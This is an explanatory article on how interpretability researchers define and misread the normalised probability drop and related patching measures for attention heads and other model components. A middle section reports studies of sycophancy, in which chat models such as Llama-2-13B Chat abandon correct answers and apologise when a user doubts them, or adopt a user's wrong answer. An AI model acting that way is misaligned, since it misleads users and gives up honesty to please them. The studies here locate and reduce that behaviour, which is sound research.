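# Direct effect as a normalised probability drop: how the measure is defined and where it misleads

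## Interventions on the parts of a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study which parts of the model produce those probabilities, and how. One of their basic tools is the intervention, in which they overwrite the output of one part while the model runs and see how this affects the answer. One measure they use to compare parts is the normalised probability drop, the share of the answer's original probability that disappears when a part is overwritten. Researchers use it as a measure of a part's direct effect when the intervention prevents later parts from responding to the change.

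### From prompt to probability

GPT-style models take in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and output a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens. A program generates text by picking a token from this distribution, appending it and running the model again. An intervention experiment usually needs only one run, called a forward pass, and only the distribution for the next token after the prompt.

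A prompt contains the question "Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?", the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth, and a last line that reads "Answer: (". The natural next token is a letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) is a Google DeepMind study of multiple-choice answering in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Its prompts end with the same open bracket because, without it, the model can spread its prediction over several almost identical tokens for the same letter. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.80 on the planet question.

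The probabilities start out as logits, raw scores that can take any value, one per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z_t is the logit of token t, then

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. To keep the arithmetic small, pretend that the four letters are the whole vocabulary, that A, C and D each have a logit of 0, and that B has a logit of 2.48. The exponentials are then 1, 1, 1 and about 12. They sum to 15, so B gets 12/15 = 0.80 and each wrong letter gets about 0.067.

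The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that logits therefore have no absolute scale. The probabilities also sum to 1, so B can lose probability because its own logit fell or because another token's logit rose.

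### The residual stream

The logits come out of a stack of layers. Much later work relies on the description of that stack in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, the token's embedding. At each position, a vector of the same length, called the residual stream, then runs through all the layers, and each layer adds something to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

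Each layer has two kinds of component that add to the stream. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. A head computes a vector from the stream at every token so far, takes a weighted average of those vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights, called the attention pattern, depend on how well the current position matches each earlier one. On the planet question, a head at the final position might put nearly all its weight on the letter B in the list of options and add a vector that raises the logit of "B". A layer has many heads, which run in parallel, and it sums their outputs.

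The other source is the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a result the same length as the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer the model normalises the stream. Chinchilla does this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries; the older LayerNorm also subtracts their mean. The unembedding matrix W_U then converts the normalised vector into logits. If W_U absorbs the learned scale factors of the normalisation, the whole readout at the final position is

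logits = W_U · (1/RMS) · (embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs)

Lieberum and colleagues write Chinchilla's output in nearly this form, but leave out the embedding. Each of the model's 80 layers has 64 heads and one MLP, so 5,200 outputs go into the sum.

This sum makes it reasonable to ask how much one head contributes to an answer, but the contributions are not perfectly separate. The RMS is computed from the whole vector, so a change in one output also rescales all the others. A head's output can also affect the answer indirectly, because every later layer takes the altered stream as its input.

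Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, giving between 234 and 1,188 components in the models they study. When they use single MLP neurons instead, the smallest count is 229,376. A head has an output at every token of the prompt, so researchers also choose whether to treat positions separately. Lieberum and colleagues usually treat one head at two positions as two components, whereas Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace a head's output at all positions together.

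### Overwriting one output

An intervention changes the output of one part of the model during a forward pass, without changing the prompt or the weights. The researcher first runs the model normally on the planet question, which is called the clean run, and records a probability of 0.80 for "B". In the intervened run, the researcher repeats the pass, but once the chosen head has computed its output, the code adds a different vector to the stream in its place. The rest of the pass continues as usual from the altered stream, and the probability of "B" is 0.60.

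Ferrando and colleagues write the result as f(x | do(f^c(x) = h̃)), where x is the prompt, f^c(x) is the output of component c, and h̃ is the vector that replaces it. The do-operator comes from causal inference, where it marks a value that somebody has set rather than observed. A head whose output is always large when the model answers "B" might still have nothing to do with the answer, and overwriting that output is a way to check.

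The normalised probability drop for this head is

(P_clean − P_int) / P_clean = (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25

so a quarter of the probability that the model gave to "B" went when the head's output went. A good deal had to be settled before that number could exist. Somebody picked the replacement vector and let the later layers react to it (or stopped them), divided by 0.80 and not by something else, measured a probability when a logit was available, counted certain tokens in the softmax, and used this question out of many. Every one of these choices will be examined below, because a different choice can give the same head a different score.

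The fall to 0.60 also doesn't show which logit changed. In the four-letter vocabulary, B's probability drops to 0.60 if its logit falls from 2.48 to 1.50 and the others stay at 0, or if its logit stays at 2.48 and only D's rises, from 0 to 1.79.

A score for one head also doesn't measure what that head does in combination with others. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), another study of multiple-choice answering, mentions changing hidden states one at a time, rather than in all combinations, as an assumption that keeps the computation manageable. With 1,188 components, changing each one separately takes 1,188 intervened runs per prompt, and covering every pair as well would take another 705,078.

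### What goes in the head's place

The replacement vector has to come from somewhere, and four sources are common.

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros, so the head adds nothing to the stream.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over some set of prompts, perhaps a thousand other four-option questions.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the head had on one other prompt, drawn at random from such a set.
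- Activation patching puts in the output that the head had on another prompt, usually one that the researcher has built to differ from the first in a known way. For the planet question this could be the same text with Mercury and Earth swapped, so that the right answer is D.

A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it specifies what the mean is taken over. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) use two kinds in *Copying Before Suppression*. In one test, they average a head's output at the last token over prompts of a particular type. In another, they average over the prompts and also over the token positions within each sentence template.

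Papers use the other names in overlapping and conflicting ways. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list resample ablation as a synonym for activation patching. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use it only when the replacement comes from an independent random prompt, and call the version with a matched prompt counterfactual ablation. They separate the two because an independent replacement contains no information about the original question, while a matched one contains some. In the planets example, the matched prompt is also about planets and includes the same four names. Lieberum and colleagues' resampling ablation falls between the two, because they draw the second prompt from the same pool but require it to have a different correct answer. The simplest usage is to call any replacement taken from another prompt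 activation patching, and to treat resample ablation as the case where that prompt is chosen at random.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to patch in activations from a matched prompt, rather than zeros or means, because the researcher can then choose which fact varies. The swapped planet question has the same language, topic and layout as the original, so patching from it can only detect effects that depend on the position of the right answer. Patching in zeros also removes any information the head was adding about the layout, such as that a letter should come next.

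If the researcher patches at the option lines rather than at the end of the prompt, swapping the options creates a choice of where to patch each vector. When Mercury moves from line B to line D, the vector from its old line can go to line D, where Mercury is now, or to line B, where it was. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) calls the first content-aligned patching and the second symbol-aligned patching, and uses both to find out whether a signal belongs to the option's text or to its letter.

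### Two directions

With two prompts in play, activations can travel either way between them. Call the original planet question the clean prompt and the swapped version the corrupted prompt. A corrupted run is then an ordinary forward pass on the corrupted prompt, with nothing replaced. (Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. As Zhang and Nanda note, such a prompt has no well-defined right answer of its own.)

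Noising puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. The probability of "B" starts at 0.80, and the researcher measures how much it falls. Denoising puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. In that run, the probability of "B" starts low, for example at 0.05, because D is the correct answer, and the researcher measures how much it rises. Papers use the term "activation patching" for either method. Zhang and Nanda define it as denoising, while Li and Subramani define it as noising.

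Noising and denoising can identify different parts of a model, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small logical example. Suppose a late head raises the logit of "B" only if two earlier heads both supply the right signal. Corrupting either earlier head in the clean run stops this, so noising identifies both. Restoring only one of them in the corrupted run has no effect, because the other still supplies the wrong signal, so denoising them one at a time misses both. Now suppose that either signal is enough by itself. Noising one head has no effect, because the other still supplies the right signal, but denoising either one brings the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it.

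The normalised probability drop measures the effect of noising as the fraction of the clean probability that the intervention removes. Zero ablation and mean ablation also count as noising because both overwrite a component's output in the clean run, though neither requires a corrupted prompt.

When both prompts are proper questions, whether an intervention counts as noising or denoising also depends on which letter the researcher tracks. Suppose a researcher puts the head's output from the swapped prompt into the run on the original prompt. This is noising if the researcher records how far "B" falls, and denoising if the researcher records how far "D", the correct answer to the swapped prompt, rises. Lieberum and colleagues measure the rise, and Ferrando and colleagues list that work under denoising. A normalised drop requires tracking the correct answer to the prompt whose run receives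 the replacement, which here is "B".

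## The normalised probability drop and its first uses

Researchers who treat the normalised probability drop as a direct effect (DE) write it in either of two forms:

DE = (P_clean − P_int) / P_clean = 1 − P_int / P_clean

The first form subtracts to find how much probability the answer lost, then divides by P_clean to express that loss as a share of the answer's original probability. The second form subtracts P_int / P_clean, the share that remained after the intervention, from 1. For the head on the planet question, that share is 0.75, so the score is 0.25. The same formula gives a total effect if the later layers are allowed to change in response to the intervention.

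### Range and sign

DE is always below 1 because softmax only outputs probabilities above 0. It comes close to 1 when overwriting a component leaves the answer with almost no probability. A score of 0 means the probability didn't change. A negative score means the answer became more probable, so the component had been lowering its probability.

There is much less room on the negative side. An intervention can at most raise the answer's probability to 1, and putting P_int = 1 into the formula gives

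DE ≥ 1 − 1 / P_clean = −(1 − P_clean) / P_clean

The right-hand side is minus the odds against the answer in the clean run. This limit is about −0.01 for P_clean = 0.99, −0.25 for P_clean = 0.80, and −9 for P_clean = 0.10. The scale therefore varies between questions, depending on P_clean.

This matters most for components that suppress the answer. Suppose overwriting a head halves the combined probability of the wrong answers. If P_clean is 0.80, that probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so P_int is 0.90 and the head's score is −0.125. If P_clean is 0.99, it falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and the score is about −0.005. The scores differ by a factor of about 25, even though the proportional effect on the wrong answers is the same. On questions that a model answers with near certainty, a heatmap of these scores can therefore show many heads that support the answer and hardly any that oppose it,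 even if the model has plenty of both.

Some papers subtract in the opposite order and report (P_int − P_clean) / P_clean, which is −DE. The most important heads then have the most negative scores, and the limits become −1 and (1 − P_clean) / P_clean. A reader who mistakes the convention can get a result backwards. When P_clean is 0.80, a score of −0.25 means that the answer lost a quarter of its probability under this convention, but that its probability rose to 1 under the DE convention.

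### Average Drop in image classification

The ratio has an earlier history in computer vision. An image classifier gives each class a confidence score, and a family of methods called class activation mapping (CAM) produces heatmaps of the image regions behind the score for one class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed a method of this kind and needed a way to compare its heatmaps with those of its predecessor, Grad-CAM. They multiplied each heatmap by the image, so that mainly the highlighted regions stayed visible, and fed the result back to the classifier. Their score, Average Drop, is

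Average Drop = (100 / N) · Σ_i max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

where Y_i is the classifier's confidence in the class on the full image i, O_i is its confidence on the masked version, and N is the number of images. In their own example, confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop of 50%.

Average Drop is DE with confidences in place of token probabilities, apart from the maximum and the averaging. Its masking removes everything outside the heatmap, so a low drop means that the heatmap kept what the classifier needed, whereas in DE a high drop after overwriting a head means that the head was needed. The maximum replaces negative drops with 0, so if confidence falls by 25% on one image and rises by 25% on another, Average Drop is 12.5%, while a plain average would be 0.

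Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted the rises separately, as the percentage of images on which confidence increased. On the ImageNet validation set, with a classifier called VGG-16, the new method had an Average Drop of 36.84 against 46.56 for Grad-CAM, and confidence rose on 17.05% of images against 13.42%. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the two measures ranked the methods differently, because the new method had the lower Average Drop (19.53 against 28.54) but confidence rose more often with Grad-CAM (21.43% against 18.96%).

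Four years later, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed a more serious weakness in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, using a heatmap that ignores both the image and the class. Their "Fake-CAM" is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. Masking with it leaves the image almost unchanged, so confidence hardly moves. On ImageNet, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15 with VGG-16 and 0.38 with ResNet-50, another classifier. Score-CAM, the best real method they tested, had 26.13 and 8.61. Fake-CAM also beat every real method on the percentage of images with increased confidence.

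Average Drop does not penalise a heatmap for keeping too much of the image, and Fake-CAM's advantage comes entirely from this. Poppi and colleagues therefore combined it with measures of how much of the image the heatmap highlights and how much the heatmap changes when the method runs again on the masked image. They converted all three so that higher is better, then took their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. With VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 0.01 out of 100 on this combined measure and Score-CAM scored 81.66. Average Drop still remained in use, and *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) lists it among the measures for a widely used kind of evaluation.

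The two papers also report different Average Drops for Grad-CAM with VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set, 46.56 in the 2017 paper and 66.42 in the 2021 one. The groups may have used different trained weights or prepared the images differently. A relative drop depends on such choices, which the formula doesn't specify.

Overwriting one head at a time mostly avoids the Fake-CAM problem, because each intervention removes the same amount. The problem returns with sets of heads, because overwriting a large enough set will eliminate almost any answer. A high drop for a set is therefore evidence about those heads only if overwriting other sets of the same size produces a smaller drop.

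### Three meanings of "normalised"

Papers on language models use "normalised" for three operations, and one score can involve more than one of them. In the normalised probability drop, it means dividing by the clean value.

Normalisation can also mean restriction to an option set, where researchers divide the answer's probability by the summed probability of a few chosen tokens. In the clean run, "B" has probability 0.80 and "D" about 0.067. Restricted to these two letters, the probability of "B" is 0.80 / 0.867, or about 0.92. Researchers do this calculation within a single run, before comparing it with another, and their choice of tokens also affects the drop.

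Finally, it can mean dividing the drop by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. On the swapped planet question, "B" has a probability of 0.05, so the gap is 0.75 and the head's score is 0.20 / 0.75, or about 0.27. A score of 1 means that patching one component moved the answer's probability all the way to its value in the corrupted run, while DE reaches 1 only if the probability falls to 0. The two measures agree when the corrupted probability is 0. Gap scaling also suits denoising, where the score is the share of the gap that the patch closes.

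### Finding the heads behind an apology

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) combined the first two operations to search for the attention heads behind sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to defer to the user. They studied exchanges in which a model answers a factual question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model backs down. Llama-2-13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, admitted a mistake after 99.92% of its correct answers and went on to give a wrong answer in 81.11% of cases. The study also covered the 7B and 70B versions, Mistral-7B, and three sizes of Qwen.

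The clean prompt contains the question, the model's answer and the user's challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The corrupted prompt changes only "don't" to "do", so patching from one prompt to the other changes little besides whether the user agrees. The experiment tracked two possible first tokens of the reply, the start of "Apologies" and the start of "Yes, I'm sure".

Their Algorithm 1 scores one component, number n, on a set of such prompt pairs. For each pair, the program takes these steps:

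1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the outputs of all components as A_r.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the outputs of all components as A_c.
3. Make a copy of A_r in which component n has its output from A_c and every other component keeps its own. This copy is A′_r.
4. Run the clean prompt with the component outputs set to A_r. These are the values they had anyway, so the resulting logits, y_o, are those of the clean run.
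5. Run the clean prompt with the component outputs set to A′_r, which gives the intervened logits, y_c.
6. Compute (F(y_c) − F(y_o)) / F(y_o), where F is a measure of how strongly the model leans towards apologising.

The program then averages the result of step 6 over all pairs. The symbol y_c is easy to misread because it comes from the intervened run, and the c does not stand for "clean". With clearer labels, the score is (F_int − F_clean) / F_clean, which is −DE with F in place of the probability.

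Step 3 justifies calling the effect direct, since a component that keeps its clean output can't respond to the change in component n. Their appendix describes a looser version, in which they freeze the other attention heads but let the MLP layers recompute. They patch only at the last token of the prompt. An MLP works on one position at a time, so with the other heads frozen, nothing could carry a change from an earlier position to the last one.

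The measure F is

F(y) = y(sycophancy) / (y(sycophancy) + y(anti-sycophancy))

In an invented example, the start of "Apologies" has a probability of 0.60 and the start of "Yes" has a probability of 0.20, so F is 0.75. If patching a head changes these probabilities to 0.54 and 0.22, F falls to about 0.71 and the head's score is −0.053, a drop of 5.3%.

This example treats y as a probability, which makes F a restricted probability with an option set of two tokens. However, the paper calls F "normalized logits" and defines y as the logits themselves. That definition works poorly if taken literally. Logits of 3 and 1 give F = 0.75, but adding 10 to every logit changes F to 13/24, or about 0.54, without changing any probability. Negative logits can also make the denominator 0. Reading y as a probability is more sensible, and the limits on DE apply only under that reading.

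In Llama-2-13B Chat, head 35 in layer 31 had the largest effect, lowering F by 5.1%. Head 39 in layer 16 lowered it by 3.8%. Most heads did very little. Chen, Huang and colleagues say about 4% had a noteworthy influence, which is about 64 of the model's 1,600 heads, but they give no numerical cut-off for "noteworthy". From the last token, the 64 heads with the largest effects put an average of 0.46 of their attention on the user's challenge, compared with 0.15 for the other heads. This fits the idea that they pick up the user's disagreement.

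The method could find heads that promote the apology more easily than heads that resist it. The model apologised nearly every time, so F_clean may well have been close to 1. If F_clean was 0.98, for example, overwriting a head could lower F by 5.1% but could not raise it by more than about 2%.

### From single heads to behaviour

An effect of 5.1% is small for the most influential head in a model, and it measures only the balance between two tokens at one position. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore checked whether the heads mattered for whole replies. They ranked all heads by effect and mean-ablated them cumulatively in that order, using averages over the corrupted prompts. A second model, Qwen-72B-Chat, judged whether each reply admitted a mistake. The apology rate of Llama-2-13B Chat fell from 100% to 18%. Its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to 44% according to the paper's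 text, or to 40% according to a figure caption.

They report no such curve for heads removed in random order, so apologies may have fallen only because removing enough heads disrupts any behaviour. The rise in accuracy is better evidence, because a model that had merely stopped working wouldn't have recovered its correct answers. The model had answered about 49% of questions correctly before the challenge, and knocking out the heads restored much of the accuracy it lost afterwards.

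They then trained only the highest-ranked heads, a method they call supervised pinpoint tuning. The training dialogues showed an assistant that stands by correct answers and apologises for wrong ones. In Llama-2-13B Chat, they tuned 64 heads, containing 168 million of the model's 13 billion parameters, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same data. The table includes results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems they used to check whether tuning had damaged other abilities.

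| Llama-2-13B Chat | Correct answers with no admission of a mistake | Correct answers kept after the challenge | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.08% | 18.89% | 33.89% |
| All parameters tuned | 61.55% | 84.06% | 25.32% |
| Top 64 heads tuned | 71.92% | 86.72% | 35.48% |
| 64 random heads tuned | 60.11% | 74.05% | not reported |

The last row is the most informative about the score. In both of the first two columns, tuning 64 randomly chosen heads gave a little over 80% of the improvement from tuning the top 64. The ranking helped, and results for random heads varied more (the standard deviation of the first figure was 7.37 points over five repeats). But most of the improvement came from tuning a small number of heads, whichever they were. On the first column's measure, the advantage over full fine-tuning shrank from 17 points in Qwen-7B to 1.2 points in Qwen-72B, while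 the Llama-2 models showed no such decline.

When they repeated the path patching after tuning, the effect of head 39 in layer 16 had fallen from 3.77% to 0.64%. Both percentages are shares of F_clean, which tuning presumably also lowered, so the absolute change in F probably shrank even more.

Another limit of a score based on apology tokens is that a model can apologise and still give the right answer. In the study's own data, Mistral-7B refused to admit a mistake after only 4.69% of its correct answers but kept 63.58% of them, so it apologised and still answered correctly in at least 59% of cases. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, separate the two behaviours for this reason and count only changes from a correct to an incorrect answer. They searched for relevant heads in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B using linear probes, simple classifiers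 trained on a head's output, so their result doesn't depend on a probability drop. They too found a sparse set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, that attend to the user's expression of doubt. Shifting the outputs of these heads lowered the rate of harmful changes from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3 and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2. This makes it more plausible that the 2024 ranking identified heads that do affect sycophancy, although the effect in Gemma-3 is modest.

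### The same problem with a gap-scaled score

In September 2026, Chen, Ying and colleagues returned to the question with a different measure in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, mostly on four-option science questions. The user only asks the question in the plain prompt, but also names a wrong option as the answer in the deceptive prompt. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on the plain prompt but answered with the user's wrong option on the deceptive one.

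They patched heads from the plain run into the deceptive run, which is denoising. With Δ as the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the letter the user named, the score is

(Δ_patched − Δ_deceptive) / (Δ_plain − Δ_deceptive)

Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run, and patching a head raises it to −1.4. The patch narrows the gap of 6 by 0.6, so the head scores 0.1. A score of 0 means that patching recovers none of the logit difference, and 1 means that it recovers all of it. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1 because logits are unbounded. A head that works against sycophancy can therefore get a large negative score even when the model is nearly certain of its answer, which is impossible with DE.

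Chen, Ying and colleagues patched the four highest-scoring early heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. (The starting figure is 100% because of how they selected the questions.) The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where patching ten heads left the share at 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. The researchers also zero-ablated the Llama heads one at a time, which raised accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44% and lowered it on plain prompts by at most 6%. They treat the two kinds of result separately because patching swaps only what differs between the prompts, whereas zeroing a head also removes its unrelated functions.

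The early heads had similar scores when the user's opinion came in a second turn, when it described the answer without naming it, and when the questions had no options. In each case, eight of the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama were the same as before. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, the challenge Chen, Huang and colleagues had used, only four of the ten were the same, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.27. Some of the heads involved had negative scores when the user named an answer and positive ones when the user only expressed doubt. Several of these encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A list of "sycophancy heads" from one kind of prompt may therefore be of little use for another.

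The sizes of the effects in the two studies aren't comparable either. The 5.1% from 2024 is a share of F_clean, and the 0.1 in the example is a share of a gap between logit differences. The interventions also differ, because Chen, Ying and colleagues let later heads respond to the patch, while the 2024 study froze them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads that carry the user's opinion are in layers 0 to 16, and the model settles on a letter only from layer 17 onwards, through other heads that read the early heads' output. If Chen, Ying and colleagues had frozen those later heads, most of the early heads' influence could not have reached the output, and the early heads might not have been identified.

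## What makes an effect direct

A head affects the answer directly when the final readout uses what the head wrote to the residual stream, and indirectly when that output changes what later components write.

### A graph with three nodes

Lieberum and colleagues introduce the distinction with a graph of three nodes. In a version for the planet question, X is the output of a head, M is the output of a later component that reads X, and Y is the logit of "B". Arrows run from X to Y, from X to M and from M to Y. If x is the head's clean output, then M has the value g(x) and the logit is f(x, g(x)). Suppose a researcher wants to know what changes when x becomes x*. There are three comparisons to make with the clean run:

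Total effect = f(x*, g(x*)) − f(x, g(x))

Direct effect = f(x*, g(x)) − f(x, g(x))

Indirect effect = f(x, g(x*)) − f(x, g(x))

The total effect is the change in the logit when the researcher overwrites X and lets M respond. The direct effect is the change when the researcher overwrites X but holds M at its clean value. The indirect effect is the change when X keeps its clean value but M takes the value it would have if X were overwritten. These effects are negative when the logit falls, whereas the normalised probability drop is positive when the probability falls.

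*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case in which the direct and total effects differ. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later component responds by adding −0.7x to the same logit. If x is 1, zero-ablating the early component has a direct effect of −1, an indirect effect of +0.7 and a total effect of −0.3.

In a real transformer, M stands for all the later components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore define the direct effect as the effect of overwriting one component while resetting everything else inside the model to its clean value. They also point out that only components at the last token of the prompt can have a direct effect on the next token, because anything written at an earlier token has to pass through an attention head.

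### Another use of the same term

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, where "direct effect" has a different meaning. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied Judea Pearl's definitions to GPT-2 in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). In one example, they use the prompt "The nurse said that" and divide the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". This ratio is about 0.14, and it rises to 13.1 when they replace "nurse" with "man".

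They then ask how much of this change goes through a particular component, called the mediator. The natural direct effect is the change in the ratio when "man" replaces "nurse" but the mediator keeps the value it had with "nurse". The natural indirect effect is the change when the text still has "nurse" but the mediator takes its value from "man".

In Pearl's usage, the direct effect is the effect of the input that bypasses the component, whereas in circuit analysis it is the effect of the component that bypasses later components. If one head carried all the influence of the word "nurse" and wrote it straight to the output, the direct effect would be zero in Pearl's sense and large in the circuit sense.

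Ordinary activation patching measures the natural indirect effect. Vig and colleagues take a head's value from one text, put it into a run on another and recompute everything after it. The result is both an indirect effect of the text and the total effect of the head. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) also equate these two effects when they replace a node with its value on a second input.

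Papers still mix up the labels. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use patching to decide which heads of Qwen3-1.7B should keep full attention when they convert the others to a kind that needs less compute. They introduce activation patching as a measure of direct effects, but later say that freezing the downstream attention outputs is the refinement that makes their measurement direct. They then call the resulting score "IE". That abbreviation is defensible if it refers to an effect of the prompt that goes through the head, but the score does not measure the head's own indirect effect. It is safer to check what the researchers froze than to rely on the name. From here on, "direct effect" has its circuit-analysis meaning.

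### Four procedures

At least four procedures can produce a number that somebody might report as a component's effect on the answer.

- Reading off the contribution. The researcher multiplies the head's clean output by the unembedding matrix and divides by the RMS of the clean run. With the RMS fixed, the logits are a sum of such contributions, so a single forward pass gives the contribution of every component. The result is in logits, and the researcher has to subtract it from the clean logit and apply softmax to get a probability drop.
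- Swapping at the end. The researcher takes the clean residual stream after the last layer, subtracts the head's output, adds the replacement, and recomputes the final normalisation and the softmax. Freezing the outputs of all other components during the intervened run gives the same result.
- Path patching with MLPs recomputed. The researcher overwrites the head's output and freezes all other attention heads, but lets the later MLP layers and the normalisation respond.
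- Ordinary patching. The researcher overwrites the head's output and lets everything after it respond, which gives the total effect.

Reading off the clean output's contribution to the answer's logit requires no replacement vector. McGrath and colleagues show that, with the RMS fixed, the exact direct effect is the replacement's contribution minus the clean output's contribution. Under zero ablation the replacement contributes nothing, so the direct effect is the clean output's contribution with its sign reversed. With other replacements, the direct effect also includes whatever the replacement adds to the logit.

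*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to find the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three unrelated names. The paper defined direct paths as those that run through residual connections and MLPs but not through other attention heads, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching three of them (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, in layer.head notation) greatly lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

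Their definition counts a head's influence through a later MLP as direct. This makes sense if the question is how heads pass information to each other, because MLPs can't move information between positions. Lieberum and colleagues treat MLPs as separate components, so they count the same influence as indirect. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, also call their method path patching, but their algorithm freezes every other node, including the MLPs, which makes it a swap at the end. (They divide the change in the answer's logit by the clean logit, which has the drawback described earlier for ratios of logits.) It is also a little unclear what *HydraHead* freezes. Tan and colleagues mention freezing only attention outputs, which would leave the MLPs free to respond, but their formula keeps all other components in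 their clean state.

The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching more generally, as an intervention on one specific path that leaves the rest of the network untouched. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had worked this general version out by giving every path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream, the expanded form is

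output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies hold the same prompt, the result is an ordinary forward pass. Putting a second prompt into x₁ alone gives the direct effect of f₀. Putting it into x₃ alone gives the effect of f₀ through f₁, and putting it into both gives the total effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Its second layer has induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by copying the token that followed it last time. One hypothesis was that what these heads copy depends only on the token's embedding, arriving directly through the residual stream. That hypothesis explained 64.1% of the heads' effect on the loss. The figure rose to 86.2% when they also allowed routes through first-layer heads at the same position, so a good part of the copied information had gone through another layer on the way.

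### A toy model with a backup head

In GPT-2 small, the heads with large positive direct effects copy the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues call them Name Mover Heads. They also found Backup Name Mover Heads, which normally don't copy the name but start to when the researchers knock out the regular ones. A toy version of the planet question shows how a backup head affects the four procedures.

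Suppose the final residual stream has only two numbers, the support for "B" and a number that is always 3 and has nothing to do with the letters. The model divides this vector by its length, which is the RMS up to a constant factor. It then multiplies the scaled support by 3.1 to get the logit of "B". The other three letters have logits of 0. In the clean run the support is 4, so the length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, the logit is 3.1 × 4/5 = 2.48 and the probability of "B" is 0.80, as before.

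The support comes from four places. Early layers add 1 and the main head adds 2. A later backup head adds nothing in the clean run, but adds 1.5 if the main head's signal is missing. A final MLP adds half of the two heads' combined support, so it adds 1 in the clean run. The researcher replaces the main head's output with a vector that adds no support.

| Procedure | Support for "B" | Length used | Logit of "B" | Probability of "B" | Normalised drop |
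|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 5 | 2.48 | 0.80 | – |
| Reading off the contribution | 2 | 5 | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Swapping at the end | 2 | 3.61 | 1.72 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Path patching, MLP recomputed | 1 | 3.16 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary patching | 3.25 | 4.42 | 2.28 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

Reading off the contribution removes the head's 2 units and keeps the vector's length from the clean run. Swapping at the end removes the same 2 units but shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the logit falls less. Path patching gives the largest drop because the MLP also stops adding its 1 unit. In ordinary patching, the backup head adds 1.5 units and the MLP adds 0.75, which restores most of the support.

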